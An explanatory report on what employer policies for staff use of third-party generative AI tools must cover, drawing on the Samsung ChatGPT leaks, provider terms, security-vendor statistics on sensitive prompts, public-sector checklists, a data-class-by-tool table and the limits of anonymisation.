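# Staff use of third-party generative AI tools: what a company policy must say about data storage, retention and protection

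## What a staff policy on AI tools governs

A staff policy on generative AI is an employer's written rules for using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at work. These tools produce text, code or images on request. Most of them run on an outside provider's servers, so whatever staff type or paste in leaves the employer's systems, and the provider holds a copy. The policy therefore needs to cover that copy as well as how staff use the tools.

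Samsung Electronics blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces until March 2023 for fear of leaks. On 11 March its semiconductor division lifted the block, with a notice asking staff to be careful with internal information and not to enter anything private. In *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, an article for The Economist Korea, Jeong (2023) counted three leaks in less than twenty days.

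One employee hit an error in a program that downloads measurement data from chip-making equipment, copied all of the faulty source code (the program text that programmers write) into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for spotting defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with an app from Naver, a Korean internet company, and gave ChatGPT the transcript to write minutes from. All three were trying to get ordinary work done faster, and nobody had broken into any system.

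Samsung first responded by capping each question at 1,024 bytes, roughly a thousand characters of English or code. That makes it awkward to paste in a whole program, but a password or a customer's address still fits. Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* that from 1 May the company temporarily banned generative AI tools on company computers in its phones and appliances division, and that it asked staff using their own devices not to upload anything about the company or their colleagues. Staff who broke the rules could be fired, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

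Samsung still had its code and its meeting recording, but it could not take back the copy on a server controlled by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Only OpenAI could delete that copy. Samsung's memo on the ban, which The Japan Times (2023) described from a Bloomberg report, gave as a reason that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete, and might reach other users. OpenAI could also use what people submitted to train its models, as Gordon noted, and text used in training is no longer a file that someone can look up and erase. It is unclear, as Jo reported, whether any of Samsung's material reached another user. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly lose control of its information, but much weaker evidence of damage.

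### Prompts, outputs and retention

A prompt is everything the user sends to the tool, and an output is whatever the tool returns. Providers have their own words for these. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the contract for individual users in Europe, calls them "Input" and "Output", and the two together "Content".

An uploaded file is part of the prompt, so someone who attaches a spreadsheet to ask about one column sends the other columns too. Staff can also send more kinds of content this way than they could in 2023. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists files, images, audio, video and data from connected services among the content OpenAI collects. Outputs need the same care. If ChatGPT wrote usable minutes of the Samsung meeting, they presumably contained much the same secrets as the transcript.

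The retention period is how long the provider keeps a copy before deleting it. Its length means little unless you know when it starts. When an individual user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI commits to removing it from its systems within 30 days of that deletion, with exceptions for security, safety and legal reasons. A conversation from March that the user deletes in October may therefore still be there in November, and one that the user never deletes can stay for as long as the account does.

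### Three routes to the same model

Each tool runs on a model, the trained system that generates the output. Staff can reach the same provider's models by three routes, each with its own contract.

| Route | Who accepts the provider's terms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal account | The individual, under consumer terms | ChatGPT for individuals; Claude Free, Pro and Max |
| Business account | The employer, under commercial terms | ChatGPT Enterprise; Claude Team and Enterprise |
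| API | The employer, under commercial terms | A company's own help-desk software that sends prompts to a model |

A personal account is still a consumer account even if the user pays for it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts its free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans under the same consumer terms. The employer is not a party to that contract, so it has no contractual right to demand deletion, even if it owns the text. OpenAI's terms for individuals require users to guarantee that they have every right and permission needed to submit their input. An engineer who pastes in company code against the employer's rules cannot honestly give that guarantee. If someone uses such an account for business, OpenAI also limits its total liability to $100 or a year's payments for the service, whichever is greater.

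With a business account, the employer buys and administers a workspace. This gives the employer some control but takes some privacy from staff, because administrators can get access to what their colleagues type. If an employee opens their own ChatGPT account with a work email address, OpenAI may transfer it, with notice, to the employer's business account, and the administrator can then see its content.

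The provider's application programming interface (API) lets a company's own software send prompts to the provider's model. Staff who use that software may not see the provider's name or realise that their text is sent outside the company.

An employer can tell very little from a product's brand name about which of these contracts applies. For example, Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to people who use it through the API or a company workspace. Two colleagues could therefore use the same assistant on the same code under different contracts. The contract affects, among other things, whether the provider may train its models on the data. Providers commonly promise business customers by default that they won't, while individuals have to opt out in their settings.

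Samsung's later history illustrates the same point. In June 2026 the phones and appliances division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Later that month, OpenAI announced that it was extending ChatGPT Enterprise to all of the company's employees in Korea (*Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees*, 2026). They include the Korean staff of the chip division, where the leaks happened. The product is still called ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, but the employer now holds the contract.

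### Personal data and confidential information

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Confidential information is any information the employer must or wants to keep secret. The name and work email of a supplier's sales contact, copied from the supplier's public website, are personal data but not confidential. Samsung's code for spotting defective equipment is confidential but appears to contain no personal data. A meeting transcript in which named colleagues discuss an unannounced product is both personal and confidential.

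Staff guidance often treats personal data and confidential business information as one category. Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024), a checklist from an American think tank on data protection, includes trade secrets and data about customers and employees in one description of "sensitive or confidential information". This is a sensible warning to staff, but it can mislead as a rule because the remedies differ. Removing the names from the transcript may deal with the personal data, if nobody can work out who was speaking, but it does not protect the information about the unannounced product. The sales contact's details are still personal data even though anyone can find them online, and an employer subject to data-protection law still has duties over them.

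### The policy, the contract and the privacy notice

People often confuse three documents: the employer's internal policy, its contract with the provider, and the privacy notice that the provider publishes for everyone.

The internal policy is an instruction from the employer to its staff. The employer can use it to forbid certain inputs, name the tools it allows and threaten discipline, as Samsung did. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that an employer short of time should at least give staff a list of acceptable and prohibited uses, a contact for cases the list does not cover, and a timeline for fuller rules. But the policy does not bind the provider. An employer that writes "the provider deletes all data after 30 days" into its policy is repeating the provider's promise, which is only as reliable as the contract between them.

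The contract sets out the provider's promises to the employer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are a fairly typical example. Anthropic agrees not to train models on the customer's content, to treat all of it as the customer's confidential information, and to share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it and who owe a similar duty of confidentiality. It will destroy the content promptly on request, except for what the law requires it to keep and copies in automated backups, which stay confidential for as long as they exist.

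Anthropic's terms limit the protection a customer gets. Anthropic may change them with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. For most claims, it owes no more than the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and nothing for lost profits. This would be poor compensation for a leaked chip design. The customer must also defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims about the inputs. If an employee pastes in a client's secrets and the client sues Anthropic, the employer may well have to pay.

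The contract is also rarely a single document. With Anthropic, for example, it includes the *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which covers personal data that the provider handles on the employer's behalf. There can be supplementary terms for particular products, which override the main agreement in a conflict under both OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Some protections depend on eligibility. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, a summary for business customers, offers "qualifying organizations" the option to set their own retention period, so a small firm should check that it qualifies before telling staff about this option. The employer's contract does not cover text that an employee enters into a personal account.

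The privacy notice, in which a provider tells the public how it handles personal data, is the easiest of these documents to find and to misuse. OpenAI excludes content it processes for business customers from its notice and refers those customers to their own agreements. An employer that copies ChatGPT's "30 days" retention period from the notice into a policy for ChatGPT Enterprise has therefore quoted the wrong document. OpenAI also says in its terms for individuals that the privacy policy is not part of the contract. Because the notice covers personal data, it is also a poor place to look for commitments about trade secrets.

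### Shadow AI, and what a policy has to settle

Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools or accounts that the employer has not approved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, treats it as a form of shadow IT, the older term for technology that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. The agency warned in a September 2026 blog post, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, that an employer can no longer see or control information that staff move to consumer services. Staff often do this out of habit. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, a report on the same guidance, quoted the agency as saying that sticking with a familiar service from one's personal life "may feel natural".

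Samsung's three employees were not using shadow AI. Their division had allowed ChatGPT, and the trouble lay in what they put into it. The opposite case is just as possible: an employee whose company has bought ChatGPT Enterprise, and who uses a personal ChatGPT account at work to tidy up a harmless paragraph, is using shadow AI and has leaked nothing. So approval has to attach to a tool on a particular kind of account, and a separate rule has to cover the data. Samsung's notice of March 2023 named a tool and, loosely, a kind of data. An employer writing a policy now has more to settle:

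- Which tool may staff use, and on which kind of account?
- Which data may they put in, and which must they keep out?
- What may they use it for? Tidying a press release and sorting job applicants are very different uses, even on the same account. OpenAI, for one, forbids individual users to rely on output about a person for employment decisions.
- Where does the provider store the copy, including anything that a connected service holds?
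- How long does the provider keep it, and from what date does it count?
- How does the provider protect it, and who can read it? The employer's own administrators belong in the answer.
- Who answers for it? Somebody has to approve tools, take questions and hear about mistakes. Somebody also needs the authority to accept the terms in the first place, since Anthropic does not allow a person to sign up on a company's behalf without the legal power to bind it.

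## How much confidential material staff put into chatbots

Samsung's three leaks all came from one division. Broader figures come mostly from security companies, whose software monitors what their customers' staff send to AI tools. Their estimates of the sensitive share range from under 3% to about 40%, largely because each company counts something different.

Harmonic Security and LayerX record activity through a browser extension. Cyberhaven tracks data as it moves between files, applications and websites, and Netskope inspects traffic to cloud services. The table below uses two Harmonic reports, *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) for the spring and *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) for the full year. The other figures come from Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) and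 Netskope's 2026 Cloud and Threat Report.

| Who counted, and when | What they counted | Share involving sensitive data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic Security, April to June 2025 | 1 million prompts | 4.4% |
| Harmonic Security, April to June 2025 | 20,000 uploaded files | 22% |
| Harmonic Security, all of 2025 | 22.5 million prompts and uploads together | 2.6% |
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Interactions with AI tools at 222 companies | 39.7% |
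| LayerX, 2025 | Files uploaded to AI tools | 40% |
| LayerX, 2025 | People who paste data into AI tools | 22% |
| Netskope, to October 2025 | People who use AI tools, in an average month | 3% |

### Prompts and files

Harmonic's spring sample, which covered more than 300 tools used by companies in the United States and the United Kingdom, contained 43,700 sensitive prompts and 4,400 sensitive files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots*. A file was about five times as likely as a prompt to contain something sensitive, which is unsurprising since people choose what they type but usually attach whole files. Files accounted for about 80% of the exposed credit card details and 69% of the exposed personal data about employees. By the third quarter of 2025, the sensitive share of files had risen to 26%, according to Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise*.

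The share of prompts that disclose potentially sensitive data has fallen in Harmonic's figures. *Study finds nearly one in 10 generative AI prompts in business disclose* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) put the share at nearly one in ten in late 2024. It was 4.4% in spring 2025 and 2.6% for the whole of that year. Staff may have become more careful, but the mix of tools also affects the rate. The annual figure covers 665 tools, and hardly any of the 4.1 million prompts to translation tools or the 2.1 million to design tools contained sensitive data. Without these two groups, the annual rate rises to about 3.5%.

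Watson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* that ChatGPT accounted for 43.9% of the year's prompts and 71.2% of the exposures. Those exposures amount to roughly 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts, close to the spring figure for all tools. Some of the apparent fall could therefore come from counting more translation and design work.

Harmonic Security's report counted 579,113 sensitive instances, or 2.6% of about 22.4 million prompts and uploads. Of these, 98,034 (about 17%) were on personal accounts. Watson's article also gives 98,034 as the total number of sensitive instances, which understates Harmonic's count about sixfold.

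Even the larger number depends on how well the software recognises sensitive text. When only a few prompts in a hundred are sensitive, a small rate of false alarms makes a big difference to the count. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, it would produce about 219,000 false alarms, more than a third of Harmonic's total. Harmonic gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to the truth. The detector presumably also misses some sensitive prompts.

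### Different definitions of "sensitive"

Cyberhaven's 39.7% is about fifteen times Harmonic's annual rate. One reason is that Cyberhaven counts data as sensitive if a client's own rules mark it so, although it excludes clients that mark everything. A company that labels its whole sales database sensitive will produce a high share even if staff paste in only a customer's name.

Cyberhaven and Harmonic also count different units. Cyberhaven's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Is Flowing Into AI Tools at Scale* (2026) counts interactions, which can be prompts, pastes or file uploads, but it draws on records of data moving from one place to another. Someone who types a general question and pastes nothing may therefore not be counted. If so, Cyberhaven's figures leave out much of the harmless chat that lowers Harmonic's rate.

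Cyberhaven's figure for the share of sensitive data has risen to 39.7%. In research it published in 2024, up to 27.4% of what employees sent to chatbots was sensitive, according to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI has sensitive info*. Some of the rise could come from customers labelling more of their data. In the six-month update to its *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), Cyberhaven counted 38.1 million movements of data into and out of AI tools in June 2026, 80% more than a year earlier, but did not revise the 39.7%.

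LayerX uses a narrower definition, counting only payment-card data and personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses. It found one or the other in 40% of the files that staff uploaded to AI tools. Neither of the two pieces of Samsung code would count under that definition, though a harmless document with its author's name and email address might. The similarity between the LayerX figure of 40% and Cyberhaven's 39.7% is therefore a coincidence.

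### The 77% figure

Many articles repeat a 77% figure from the LayerX report, but they differ on what it measures. One article's headline gives it as the share of employees who share company secrets, while its text gives it as ChatGPT's share of all access to chatbots (Underhill, 2025, *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*).

In LayerX's own report, the 77% are people who paste data of any kind into AI tools. Only 22% of them, or 17% of the whole group, paste personal or card data.

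LayerX is less clear about which group the 77% is a share of, writing "employees" in some places and "users" in others. It can't be all employees, because only 45% of them use AI tools. *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT*, a news extract on Briefly, treats the 77% as a share of AI users, which fits. In that case, about 35% of all employees paste something into an AI tool, and about 8% paste personal or card data. That 8% is still a lot of people, but it is about a tenth of the headline figure.

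LayerX's report also defines its 62% figure in two ways, as the share of people who paste personal or card data into messaging apps and as the share of pastes that contain such data. It gives no sample size. Its figures are best treated as rough.

### Violations at the average company

Netskope counts breaches of its customers' own rules. In the year to October 2025, the average organisation recorded 223 breaches a month in which staff sent sensitive data to AI tools, twice as many as a year before. The average for the top quarter of organisations was 2,100 a month. At the average organisation, about 3% of the people using AI tools committed all of these breaches.

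The same organisation sent about 18,000 prompts a month, so there was roughly one violation for every 80 prompts. This rough rate is much closer to Harmonic's figures than to Cyberhaven's.

A company can only record a violation if it has a rule that the software can apply. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection rules for AI tools, so Netskope regards its count as an underestimate. A company that tightens its rules will probably see its count rise, even if staff behave as before. Netskope's July 2026 report defines a violation as an attempt to send data against the rules, so the count may include attempts that the software blocked, in which no data leaked.

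That newer report covers a subset of customers and gives weekly figures. Average weekly violations rose from 44 to 69 over the year, while prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731. Violations per hundred prompts therefore fell by half, from about 2.9 to 1.5. This rate may be a poor measure of how careful people are, because Netskope attributes most of the extra prompts to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision and can send dozens of prompts while the user types one.

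Zscaler, another security company, recorded over 410 million violations linked to ChatGPT in 2025, about 700 times Harmonic's total for all tools. Each violation is an alert from Zscaler's data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving a company and issues a warning or blocks it. Zscaler analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions, according to *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026). An employer cannot estimate its own risk from the total without knowing how many companies or users it covers, but the 99% growth in a year is in line with Netskope's doubling.

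### Personal accounts

By October 2025, 47% of the people using AI tools in Netskope's data used a personal account at least some of the time, down from 78% a year earlier. In the July 2026 report, the figure was 44%, with 30% using only personal accounts and 14% using both personal and company accounts. The share stopped falling around March 2026 and has risen slightly since, so buying more licences may not end the use of personal accounts.

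Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, which Akamai has bought. It also gives a figure of 47%, but this is the share of conversations, not people, without a work email address. Of the conversations under a work email address, 14.4% ran on a personal plan. In total, about 55% of all conversations took place outside a business account, and a check on email addresses alone would miss those on personal plans under work addresses.

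The figures for single tools vary much more. Cyberhaven reports that 32% of ChatGPT use is on personal accounts, while Akamai reports over 60%. Cyberhaven's figure for Claude is 58%. The ChatGPT figures probably differ because the two firms have different customers, and a company that has bought ChatGPT Enterprise will see less personal use of it.

In a Harmonic study of nearly two million minutes of AI use, 64.5% of the activity on personal and free accounts was work, according to CIO Influence's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time*. Legal and governance staff did 81% of their AI work on company plans, while operations staff did 18%, so a company-wide average can hide a department that does most of its AI work outside the company's contract.

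Most of the exposure Harmonic detected came through tools the employer had provided, and only 17% went through personal accounts. It is debatable whether the rest should count as exposure. One of the six tools that account for 92.6% of the detected exposure is Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, and Harmonic accepts that putting approved legal data into Harvey could be fine. Its total therefore mixes material that should never have left the company with material that went where the employer intended.

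### What people admit in surveys

Surveys avoid the detector's errors but depend on what people know and are willing to say. BlackFog, which also sells security software, published a survey of security leaders in November 2026. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reported that 47% had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool at their organisation. An approved tool was involved in 77% of those incidents. (This has nothing to do with LayerX's 77%.)

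Almost all respondents (98%) already had a policy on AI use. Only 48% could produce any record of the kinds of data that had left through AI tools, so many of the others were presumably answering from memory or from incidents that came to light. The 47% figure for exposure is more likely to be too low than too high, unless respondents used the term loosely. The finding about approved tools fits Harmonic's, and Samsung's leaks followed the same pattern.

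The closest to an independent survey is by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, though its partner CybSafe sells security-awareness software. They polled 6,500 people in seven countries. Of these, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They mentioned internal documents (50%), client data (44%) and financial data (42%). These last three figures must be shares of the people who admitted sharing, since 50% is more than 43%.

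It is a long way from 43% to Netskope's 3%, but the two are compatible. People who say they share sensitive information may do so a few times a year, whereas Netskope counts those whom the software caught in an average month. Respondents also decide for themselves what is sensitive. The survey is good evidence that the habit is common and weak evidence of how much data leaves. (Whether staff know they are breaking a rule is a separate question.)

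### The interests of the counters

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell a remedy, and their conclusions tend to match their products. LayerX, which sells a browser extension, concludes that only control in the browser will work. Netskope, which sells software that can block AI tools, reports that blocking unwanted ones has generally been very effective. Harmonic, which sells software that monitors and guides staff, calls blocking futile. These conclusions contradict each other if taken as general rules.

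Figures from companies with a commercial interest could still be too low. Harmonic says that its customers are probably more security-conscious than most, and that its spring sample leaves out phone apps and direct API connections. As Axios noted, exposure could well be higher at companies that do no monitoring. But broad definitions and false alarms push the figures up. Settling the matter would take a count from a random sample of employers, using an agreed definition, and nobody has published one.

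An employer that wants to know how often its own staff put sensitive material into chatbots has to define "sensitive" first and then count prompts and files separately. Changes in a company's rate over time are more reliable than the rate itself, but only while its rules and its mix of tools stay the same.

### Which data staff expose most

Code made up 26.5% of the instances Harmonic detected in its annual count, followed by legal text (22.3%), material on mergers and acquisitions (12.6%), financial projections (7.8%) and investment portfolios (5.5%). Most of this is confidential information that need not identify anyone, so a policy that covers only personal data would miss much of it.

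Netskope uses different categories. In the year to October 2025, source code made up 42% of generative AI data violations, regulated data (personal, financial or health records) 32% and intellectual property 16%. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 source code and regulated data each made up 35%, intellectual property 20%, and passwords and keys 10%. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* gives 54% for regulated data, but in Netskope's report that figure is for personal cloud apps such as file storage.

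Code may rank so high partly because programmers use AI the most. Cyberhaven found that more than 60% of employees in engineering departments use AI tools, nearly 20 percentage points more than in marketing, the next highest. Of all the data staff put into AI tools, sensitive or not, Cyberhaven found more sales data (14.5%) and research (10.7%) than code (8.3%). A company with few programmers would probably have a different ranking.

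Staff also paste passwords and access keys into chatbots. An access key is a string of characters that lets one program into another, and programmers often leave keys in the code they paste. Harmonic found 5,903 credentials in the year, about 1% of its total, but access keys made up 12.8% of exposures through coding tools. Anyone who obtains a working key can quickly get into the system behind it, so an employee who pastes one needs to report it at once so that it can be replaced, which is easier than replacing a chip design.

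### A case at the top of a security agency

Seniority and training don't prevent these mistakes. In January 2026, news outlets reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure from attack, had put internal government documents into ChatGPT.

Akamai does not name the official. It describes the upload as a mistake by a highly trained user trying to get through routine analysis, much as Samsung's engineers were, and says no attacker was involved. The incident led to a review of how federal agencies share information with outside AI providers.

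The documents contained sensitive operational information and were meant for internal use, but they were not classified. A rule that barred only classified material would not have covered them.

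## Rules on which tools and which data staff may use

To prevent mistakes like those at Samsung and CISA, an employer has to decide which kinds of data staff may enter into which kinds of tool. Several public bodies and think tanks have published checklists that help, but they leave most of these decisions to the employer.

### The Hong Kong checklist

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), published its *Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees* in March 2025. Wong (2025), an assistant commissioner, went through it item by item in a presentation, *PCPD's Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees*. The Commissioner explained it in *Fostering AI Security* (2025), an article in the magazine Hong Kong Lawyer.

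| Heading | What the employer should settle |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Which tools staff may use, whether public or built in-house; for which tasks, such as drafting or summarising; whether the rules cover everyone or only some departments, ranks or employees |
| Personal data | Which types and amounts of information staff may enter, and which types they may not; what they may use the output for, and whether they must first anonymise personal data in it; where they store the output and when they delete it; how the rules fit the employer's other policies |
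| Lawful and ethical use | A ban on unlawful or harmful use; a duty to check outputs for accuracy and to correct and report biased ones; when and how to label or watermark AI-generated material |
| Data security | Which devices and which people may use the tools; strong, unique passwords and a second proof of identity at login; strict security settings; a duty to report incidents |
| Breach of the rules | The possible consequences for staff |

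The word "amounts" matters because an employee who pastes in one customer's email to draft a reply and an employee who uploads the whole customer database are both entering customer data, but a mistake with the database would be far worse. Most staff rules limit only the type of data employees may enter, while Samsung's 1,024-byte cap limited only the amount.

Staff should also report any unauthorised entry of personal data into a tool, even if nothing has visibly leaked, because the Commissioner counts the entry itself as an incident.

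An employer could complete every item on the checklist without finding out how long the provider keeps its copy of outputs. Staff must store outputs under the employer's information management policy and delete them under its data retention policy, but these rules cover the employer's copy, such as a summary saved on a shared drive. The provider's copy is subject to the provider's own retention schedule.

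In early 2026 the regulator examined 60 organisations, half of them with more than 500 employees. All 24 that used personal data in AI systems let staff use generative AI at work. Of these, 17 had written rules on the checklist's subjects and five more planned to write some, according to PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). The regulator found no breaches of Hong Kong's privacy law, but its published results don't show whether staff follow the rules.

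### How the American and Canadian guidance differs

The Future of Privacy Forum's checklist, last updated in June 2024, suggests telling staff to keep sensitive information, trade secrets and personal data out of any tool whose terms leave it unclear whether the data is protected. Taken alone, this would require employees to read and understand the provider's terms, which is difficult when two colleagues can use the same product under different contracts. The think tank also wants staff to use only tools that the employer has approved for specific purposes, so in practice the people who approve the tools should read the terms.

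The think tank asks for more disclosure than Hong Kong does. It says staff should disclose whether AI produced all or part of any work, even internal work, and should have a way to submit new uses for review. It has no separate item on storing or deleting outputs.

Canada has a firmer rule for its federal public servants, who must not enter personal information into publicly available online AI tools. The supplier might store a copy, which would make the entry an unlawful disclosure (Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*). Because the concern is storage, switching off training in the settings would not be enough, although the government recommends doing that too. Public servants may enter personal information into systems that the government controls or configures, if the right safeguards are in place. They may enter other information only into tools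 that suit its security classification.

The Canadian page is dated 12 August 2026, but parts of the text are older. It still uses ChatGPT-3.5 as its example of a model with outdated knowledge. A company should also be careful with the page's advice to register for AI tools with a work email address. Doing so helps with record-keeping but does not turn a personal account into a business account.

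Canada's approach is the easiest to extend to a whole company because it links the class of data to the tool. But an employer that follows any of the three approaches still has to decide which data staff may enter into which tools.

### A table of data and tools

Universities often publish such decisions, and their lists are a useful starting point for a company. The table below uses four classes of data:

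- Public information is anything already published.
- Internal information is everyday material that the company would rather keep in-house, such as staff directories, meeting agendas and project plans.
- Confidential information would damage the company or a client if it got out. Examples are source code, contracts and most customer records.
- Restricted information is secret too, but needs an extra check because a single leak could do serious harm or because special laws apply. Examples are health details, card numbers and plans for a merger.

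An employer should define its data classes with examples, because labels vary between organizations. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Enterprise AI Solutions* puts health data under "confidential", while the University of Waterloo in Canada has a "highly restricted" class above "restricted".

Besides personal and business accounts, the table includes zero data retention (ZDR) services and self-hosted models. With ZDR, the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. A self-hosted model runs on computers the company controls, so no outside AI provider receives the prompt.

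| Data | Personal account | Business account | API with ZDR | Self-hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Yes, unless it is about people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | No | Yes, for listed tasks | Yes, in approved software | Yes, with limited access |
| Restricted | No | Normally no | With written approval | With written approval |

**Public data.** This data is not secret, so a personal account is usually enough. The University of Arizona allows only public data in tools without an enterprise licence, whether free or paid. The table makes an exception for data about people because a supplier's published contact details are still personal data, and the employer has no contract with the tool's provider that covers them. A question about public data can also be sensitive. For example, someone who pastes in a competitor's published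 accounts and asks what the business would cost to buy reveals a possible acquisition. The other three tools offer more protection than public data needs.

**Internal data.** The policy should keep internal data, such as meeting agendas, off personal accounts. One agenda there would do little harm, but a year of them would show who is working on what, and the employer could not demand their deletion. Staff lose nothing by using the business account, if there is one, and a typical business contract gives this material enough protection. An API with zero data retention (ZDR) is also fine because it leaves less data with the provider, as is a self-hosted model, which sends the provider nothing.

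**Confidential data.** Samsung's leaks show why staff should not put confidential data into personal accounts. The entry for business accounts is the most debatable in the table. Brigham Young University's *ChatGPT Edu Data Guidelines* let staff put most confidential data into ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, when they have a legitimate business need, citing the protections in the university's contract. But the provider still holds a copy, and its liability is capped too low to cover the loss of a chip design. The employer should therefore list the tasks that are worth the risk, such as reviewing code or comparing contracts, and exclude any data that a client's contract forbids it to share.

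Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider discards prompts, but the company's own software may still log every one. The company should therefore approve each piece of software individually, after someone has checked its logs. A self-hosted model keeps data away from AI providers but not from colleagues, so the company should limit access. If the model runs on rented cloud servers, the cloud company is also an outside party.

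Staff may never enter restricted data into an AI tool through a personal account. A business account normally isn't acceptable either, since the text stays on the provider's servers and the company's administrators may be able to read it. Universities disagree about this. The University of Maryland, Baltimore, requires staff to use Microsoft Copilot, under the university's licence, for protected data, including health data, whereas Saint Joseph's University's *What data can I use in AI tools?* lists protected health information among the data staff may not use with AI. An employer whose contract specifically covers health data could reasonably follow Maryland's approach.

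Each approval of a tool should name the kinds of data staff may use with it. The University of Arizona allows student records in its general tool, U of A GenAI, but not health records covered by US health-privacy law. Its Soteria tool allows those health records but not student records. Zero data retention and self-hosting lower the risk but do not remove the need for approval. UW–Madison's *UW Generative AI Services & Policies* requires a cybersecurity evaluation before staff use sensitive or restricted data with OpenAI's API through the university's Microsoft cloud service. A self-hosted system can still expose a dismissal file to every IT employee who can read its logs.

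Staff should not enter passwords or access keys into any of these tools. A dummy value is enough when they need help fixing the code around a key.

The employer also has to keep the table up to date. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* warns that a tool's approval for a class of data may change, so it makes sense to keep the list of tools outside the policy and make someone responsible for it. The Information and Privacy Commission, the privacy regulator of New South Wales, does this in its *IPC Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), which gives one team the job of maintaining a list of approved internal tools.

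### A complaint with health details

Suppose a hotel guest writes to complain that the kitchen served her walnuts although she had told staff about her allergy. She was seven months pregnant and spent the night in hospital. The hotel manager wants a half-page summary for the regional director.

The letter contains health details, so it is restricted and staff may not use a personal account for it. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Privacy risks associated with the use of generative AI tools* (2026) illustrates the risk with an invented case in which an employee uploads reports about people's mental health through a personal account. The provider trains its model on them by default, and months later the model reproduces the details for a researcher.

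Staff normally can't enter restricted data in the hotel's business account either, so the manager can ask for approval. It makes sense to approve a use, such as summarising complaints in one named tool, rather than a single complaint, because other complaints will mention health too. The approver should ask what the summary is for. The Canadian government classes summaries of client information as a higher-risk use, and a mistake in this one could affect whether the guest gets compensation.

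An approval is worth the trouble for a company that receives hundreds of letters, but for a single letter the manager would probably do better to read it and write the summary without the tool.

### Why removing names is often not enough

The manager might instead delete the guest's name, address, email and booking number and treat the rest as harmless. That would leave the hotel, the date, the dish, the allergy, the pregnancy and the night in hospital. Any colleague who was on duty would know who she is, and a relative or a nurse might too.

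Replacing names with codes and keeping a list that links the two is pseudonymisation, which anyone with the list can reverse. Data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably work out who it describes. New South Wales law, for example, covers information about a person whose identity is apparent or "can reasonably be ascertained" from the information.

A few demographic details can be enough to identify someone. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to make 87% of Americans unique. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the figure at 63%. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, even in an incomplete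 dataset.

Those studies used tables of data, whereas a complaint is ordinary prose. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and current models are presumably better. Anonymising the comments first with a commercial tool made the inferences harder but did not prevent them. The models inferred characteristics, not names, but place, sex and age are the kind of details that Sweeney and Golle found revealing.

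Even if a guest's details are unique in a dataset, somebody would have to search for another source that links them to a name to identify her, such as the hotel's booking system or her own post about her stay. The provider has little reason to do that, but the danger is greater if the text leaks.

The manager could remove more detail and write only, "A guest with a food allergy became ill after a meal and needed hospital treatment." That would be hard to trace, but the manager would already have written the summary, leaving nothing for the AI tool to do. Removing identifiers is more useful for large batches, where software can strip out names and booking numbers and a person can check a sample.

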